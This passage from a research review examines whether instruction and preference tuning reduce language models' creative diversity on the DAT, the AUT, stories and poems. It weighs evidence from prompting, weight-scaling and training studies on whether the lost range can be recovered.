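In other experiments, further training did not have its usual effect. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on experiments outside its training data. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, extra training on a word-association game raised the DAT diversity score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, although two smaller models showed no such gain. Both results suggest that the content of the training matters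 a great deal, though neither measures variety across repeated answers.

On present evidence, training data better explain the size of the loss during SFT, the stage with the largest loss in both Olmo families. No study has separated the two explanations for preference tuning. A researcher could do so by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts, using answers from a single chatbot for one copy and from many people for the other, and then applying identical preference tuning to both.

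### What to expect on the AUT and the DAT

These studies support a fairly confident prediction that a tuned model's answers to the AUT, such as uses for a brick, should vary less from sample to sample than its base model's. Most of the change should occur during SFT, and a smaller part during preference tuning. The stories and the NoveltyBench prompts provide the best evidence, because both allow many good answers. The size of the loss is much harder to predict. The 62% figure for the reasoning line averages over tasks as different as mathematics and summaries, and part of it comes from removing errors.

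The evidence supports few conclusions about originality ratings on the AUT. The poetry contests suggest that a base model's best ideas may be more original, but they involved only four topics and compared whole post-training recipes.

For the DAT, the number of different nouns across repeated lists should fall in the same way, even if the score of a single list rises, as happened with Mistral 7B. Besides improving rule-following, tuning may raise the score by encouraging a model to spread out the items within one answer, as the tuned Llama models' avoidance of repeated numbers suggests.

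No published study appears to have given the DAT or the AUT to a model after each stage of its training. *CreativityNeuro* applies both tests to tuned models before and after a direct change to their weights. The Olmo 3 checkpoints would make a stage-by-stage test easy. The base model and the three checkpoints from each supervised line make seven models, so 100 DAT lists from each would require only 700 short answers. These would show whether the DAT score and the number of different nouns move in opposite directions, and at which stage this begins.

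## Whether a tuned model's narrowed range can be recovered

A tuned model that keeps giving the same few uses for a brick may have lost its base model's other ideas, or it may still be able to produce them but with very low probability. Comparing the base and tuned models cannot show which is true. *The Alignment Tax* concludes that alignment suppresses diversity in Qwen3-14B's knowledge, but the tuned version's answers would also have become more alike if tuning had erased that knowledge. Researchers can learn more by changing the tuned model or its prompts and checking whether the variety returns.

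### Lost or suppressed

The distinction between suppressed and lost ideas is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer some probability. Suppose a base model suggests a step for hedgehogs once in 200 answers and its tuned version does so once in 20,000. The chance of seeing the idea at least once in 100 answers is 39% for the base model and 0.5% for the tuned model. An experimenter who read only the tuned model's 100 answers would think it had lost the idea. A practical rule is to call an idea suppressed if some modest change that does not supply the idea makes it likely again, and lost if no such change does.

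If tuning only suppressed the ideas, a new prompt with no examples should bring many of them back, and so should adjusting the model's existing weights, even without showing it a good answer. If tuning erased the ideas, both changes should mostly rearrange what the tuned model already says or add noise.

Further training is a weaker test of recovery because it can teach a model ideas it never had. It is informative mainly when the training examples come from the tuned model itself.

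Raising the temperature makes unusual ideas more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Making the Olmo 3 reasoning models skip their written reasoning did not restore their diversity.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a change to the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, so they may not match the ones the sampler uses.

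The method comes from a theory about why preference tuning narrows a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, and found that raters judged an answer more helpful if a base model considered it more typical. If the reward in the standard formula for preference tuning includes a bonus of α log *p*₀(*y*) for typical text, an answer's probability becomes proportional to

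*p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Here *r*(*y*) is the answer's quality without the bonus, and *p*₀(*y*) and β are defined as before. Among equally good answers, only the power changes their relative probabilities. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a doorstop that was four times as likely as the hedgehog step becomes 16 times as likely. Halving the temperature would have the same effect on those answers. Their order stays the same and none disappears, so the theory predicts suppression.

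The theory cannot be the whole explanation, because tuning also changed the order of the answers in Ansari's random-number test. The theory also concerns preference data, but most of the narrowing in the paper's own comparison happened before preference tuning.

That comparison measured the diversity of poems written by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu 3 models made from it. Diversity was the average semantic distance between poems, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. When each prompt asked for a single poem, the tuned models scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 71% of the loss came from SFT.

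With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. After DPO, the model retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity with this method and 23.8% with the ordinary prompt, so verbalized sampling closed about 56% of the gap between the ordinary prompt and the base model. This is the clearest evidence that a prompt can restore part of a base model's range, although it comes from one family of models and one kind of writing.

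The measure also favours prompts that ask for lists, because variety within one response can produce a high score even if repeated responses are identical. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 poems per prompt, in lists of five. Suppose a model gave the same list all six times. Of the 435 possible pairs of poems, 75 would pair a poem with its own copy and 360 would contain two different poems. The average distance would still be 83% of the average distance between poems within the list.

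Asking for a plain list of five, without probabilities, is a good control for this. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved 93% of the improvement, but for stories it achieved almost none. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little advantage in also asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, and a request that also asked for probabilities reached 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

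The ratings in the table measure difference, not originality, but some of the differences are clearly in the ideas. For the opening "Without a goodbye," the ordinary prompt produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a dance. The simplest version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality scores that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave, though less for larger models. More elaborate versions raised those scores for larger models.

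Other prompts also increase variety without supplying ideas. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), telling a model to stand out from other responses to the same task raised the average distance between answers by 0.039 for GPT-5.4 and 0.062 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automatic measure of quality also rose.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, told models how their answers should differ, such as in tone, genre or point of view. When asked for a metaphor about time, three tuned models usually produced one about a river. Their answers covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much area on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings when the instructions were more specific.

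Jain and colleagues also checked whether distance between embeddings matches the differences that people notice. For creative writing, distance had a correlation of 0.79 with the majority view of 11 people, while the correlations for three model judges with task-specific instructions ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. This is fairly good support for using distance to measure variety, but it comes from only 15 pairs of answers and doesn't show which answers are better.

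All these results suggest that tuning suppresses a model's range rather than erasing it, since a prompt that contains no new ideas cannot restore lost ones. But only the poem experiment included a base model, and none of the studies used the DAT or the AUT.

### Changing the weights

*CreativityNeuro* does use both tests. It describes a way to make a tuned model more divergent by strengthening some of its existing weights, the numbers that determine how signals pass through the network. The method has four steps:

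1. The researchers write ten prompts that call for creativity and ten that do not. One pair of sets includes "Surprise me" and "Be precise".
2. They run both sets through the model and score every weight for importance. The score is the weight's absolute size multiplied by the strength of the signal reaching it, added up over all prompts and tokens. A weight of −0.5 that receives a signal of strength 4 adds 2 to its score.
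3. In each layer, they select the most important weights for the creative prompts, such as the top 10%, and remove any that are also in the top 10% for the other prompts.
4. They multiply the remaining weights by 1 + α, where α sets the strength of the change. With an α of 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3.

The model is given no sample answers, so it cannot have learned new ideas from them. If its ideas improved, that would be good evidence that tuning had suppressed the better ones.

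The researchers applied the method to six tuned Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They ran the DAT at temperatures of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and averaged the results. The altered models averaged the 94.1st percentile of human scores, and the largest gain was 14 percentile points. The unaltered models averaged the 87.9th percentile when guided by creative prompts. If human scores are normally distributed, the difference between these averages is roughly 2.6 DAT points. The method also beat changes to top-p, a limit on the number of candidate tokens, and a penalty on repeated words.

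Activation steering did almost as well, at 93.9. This technique adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it writes, without changing the weights. The researchers calculated the pattern from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring DAT lists. When they calculated it from the creative and ordinary prompts instead, the average was only 87.8.

For each model, the researchers chose the settings with the best DAT scores from at least 96 combinations, so some of the gain must be luck. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 4, the best of 96 equally good settings would appear about half a DAT point better than it is, which is too little to explain the largest gains.

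Repeated lists also became more varied, with the share of words from a model's ten most-used words falling from 25.5% to about 15%. But a model that has stopped following the task can also score well on the DAT by producing unrelated nouns. The change also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.13 percentage points. When the researchers tried to protect the weights that mattered for MMLU, accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points.

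The AUT is a better test of whether the ideas improved, because the researchers did not use it to choose the settings and people rated the answers. Originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, with significant gains in four of the six models. With an increase of this size, a randomly chosen rating of an altered model's answer would be higher than one of an unaltered model's about 60% of the time. Surprise rose by 0.43 standard deviations. Activation steering did not reliably improve the ratings. The statistical tests treat every rater as independent, but each version of a model supplied only 20 answers, so the results are less certain to hold for new answers than they appear.

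The altered models' answers were more original but less useful. One altered model suggested hollowing out a book and gluing in wooden strips to make a giant marimba, which raters found surprising but not very useful. Even among the unaltered models' answers, originality and usefulness had a correlation of −0.49. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness was 15.2% higher after the change, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The method may therefore have made the models' answers stranger without giving them a better range to choose from.

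It also added little variety on the AUT, even though it raised originality more than activation steering did. The similarity between a model's own answers fell by only 2.4%, compared with 6.6% under activation steering.

These results favour suppression, but they would be stronger with a control that scaled an equal number of randomly chosen weights. If that raised originality just as much, the cause would be general disruption rather than the release of creative ability. The study also tested no base models, so it cannot show how much of the tuned models' range returned. The Llama and Qwen models have published base versions that could be tested in the same way.

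### Learning from the model's own second drafts

*Diverse, not Short* changes the training instead, using examples written by the tuned models. The researchers asked a model for a five-sentence story containing three given words, then asked it to rewrite the story with a different plot, characters and opening in the same number of words. The second drafts were more varied on average, which is a small piece of evidence that tuning had suppressed the models' range.

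The researchers started with 200,000 pairs of drafts per model and kept those in which the second draft scored higher for both diversity and quality and the two drafts differed in length by at most five words. They used 3,000 pairs for DPO, with the second draft as the preferred answer.

The limit on length matters because many measures of diversity favour short texts. A short story has fewer chances to repeat a word, so a model trained to score well may learn to write shorter stories instead of more varied ones. The researchers tried an earlier method without the limit, and the stories chosen as preferred were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. After training on these stories, Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories of about 111 words, down from 123. With length controlled, its stories grew to 139 words.

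The table shows DAT and AUT results before and after the length-controlled training. The DAT distance uses BERT embeddings, so it is not comparable with ordinary DAT scores. The AUT distance is between each use and the object's name.

| Tuned model | DAT distance | Share of DAT words that were different | AUT distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.754 → 0.764 | 46% → 49% | 0.888 → 0.888 |
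| OLMo 2 7B | 0.748 → 0.764 | 61% → 63% | 0.884 → 0.886 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.723 → 0.736 | 34% → 33% | 0.894 → 0.897 |

The DAT gains are small, each between 1 and 1.6 times its standard error. All three models improved, but no single model's gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. The 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on the smaller OLMo's stories, produced words that were further apart in meaning within each list but used fewer different words across its lists.

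The AUT results hardly changed. They measure only distance, since nobody rated the uses for originality. Four people judged the newly trained model's stories more varied than the original's in 50% to 72% of comparisons. Automatic quality scores fell slightly for Llama and rose slightly for both OLMo models.

The original models, which the paper calls "base models", had already been instruction-tuned. The study therefore shows that a tuned model can learn a little more variety from its own outputs, but it doesn't show that the model can regain the range it had after pretraining.

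### Learning from people's creative answers

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 kinds of creativity test, along with people's ratings. From these they made 42,058 training pairs, each with a more creative and a less creative answer to the same prompt. Of these pairs, 4,388 came from the AUT.

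Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight. Ismayilzada and colleagues multiplied each pair's contribution to the training loss by

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the scores describe the preferred answer and the λ values set how much each quality counts. Suppose only diversity counts, and two preferred uses for a rope score 0.9 and 0.3. The pair with the more unusual use then has three times the weight in training.

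The researchers further trained the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested them on new prompts from seven tasks, including the AUT. The new versions scored much higher than the original models and GPT-4o on novelty, diversity and surprise. Adding quality to the training formula improved quality but reduced the other gains. The results are averaged across all seven tasks, so they do not show how much the models improved on the AUT alone.

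Similar formulas for diversity, novelty and surprise guided the training and scored the results, so a model could score well by learning what the formulas reward. Human judgments are a better guide to originality. In 320 comparisons of sentence endings, people generally found the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than the original Llama, GPT-4o and a model trained with ordinary DPO. A version also trained for quality did slightly less well. The test used only four prompts and the answers from each model with the highest automatic scores, so it is weak evidence about typical answers.

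The answers to "At a sleepover we ..." show both the benefit and the drawback. The original Llama wrote about a basement that became a mystical "Dreamscape" of secrets and whispered promises. One new version described building a rollercoaster out of air mattresses, while another suggested operating on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland. The researchers also noticed more unsafe and toxic answers from the new versions, even to harmless prompts. The training data for these versions included tests that ask for ways to take revenge or sabotage someone.

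This method provides the least evidence about whether tuning had erased the models' ideas, because the models got new ideas from people's answers. The study's "base models" were again instruction-tuned, so the results do not show whether the new versions matched the range of a model that had only been pretrained.

### The same score from different ideas

A tuned model could regain its base model's full score without regaining the same ideas. Suppose a new prompt raised the number of different words in the tuned Mistral 7B's forty DAT lists from 15 to 351, the base version's count. Those words could still be almost entirely different from the ones the base model tends to choose.

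To check whether a tuned model has recovered the base model's range or only matched its word count, an experimenter could run the base model a second time. Suppose the base model's two sets of forty lists had 150 words in common. If the tuned model's new lists shared about 150 words with the base model's first set, the old range would probably have returned. If they shared only 40, the tuned model would have reached the same count with a different vocabulary. On the AUT, the experimenter could use the coverage measure for the same check, with the base model's answers in place of people's.

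An even more direct test would calculate the probability that the tuned model gives to its base model's answers, with the ordinary prompt and with the new one. This would detect ideas too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. The experimenter would need to add up the probabilities of several wordings of each idea to avoid mistaking a change in style for a lost idea.

In the nearest published test, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, then averaged the results over ten trials. The probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of pretraining text, whereas ordinary requests kept producing states such as California and Texas. The tuned model had evidently kept a good sense of how often people mention each state. The result may not carry over to divergent-thinking tests, because a model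 can list all fifty states from general knowledge and guess which are mentioned most, but there is no standard list of uses for a brick.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system that combines the output of two models. On NoveltyBench, combining a base model with a tuned one worked significantly better than combining two tuned models, which suggests that base models can still contribute something useful. The base model may have supplied ideas that tuning had erased, or ideas that the tuned models would also have produced with a better prompt.

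The base model's range may not be the best target. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* found that answers were already very similar after SFT and suggests that convergence may begin before any alignment, but SFT alone could have caused the similarity. If the base model's range is already narrow, training on many people's answers could teach a tuned model ideas that its base rarely produced, and those new ideas might raise its score above the base model's.
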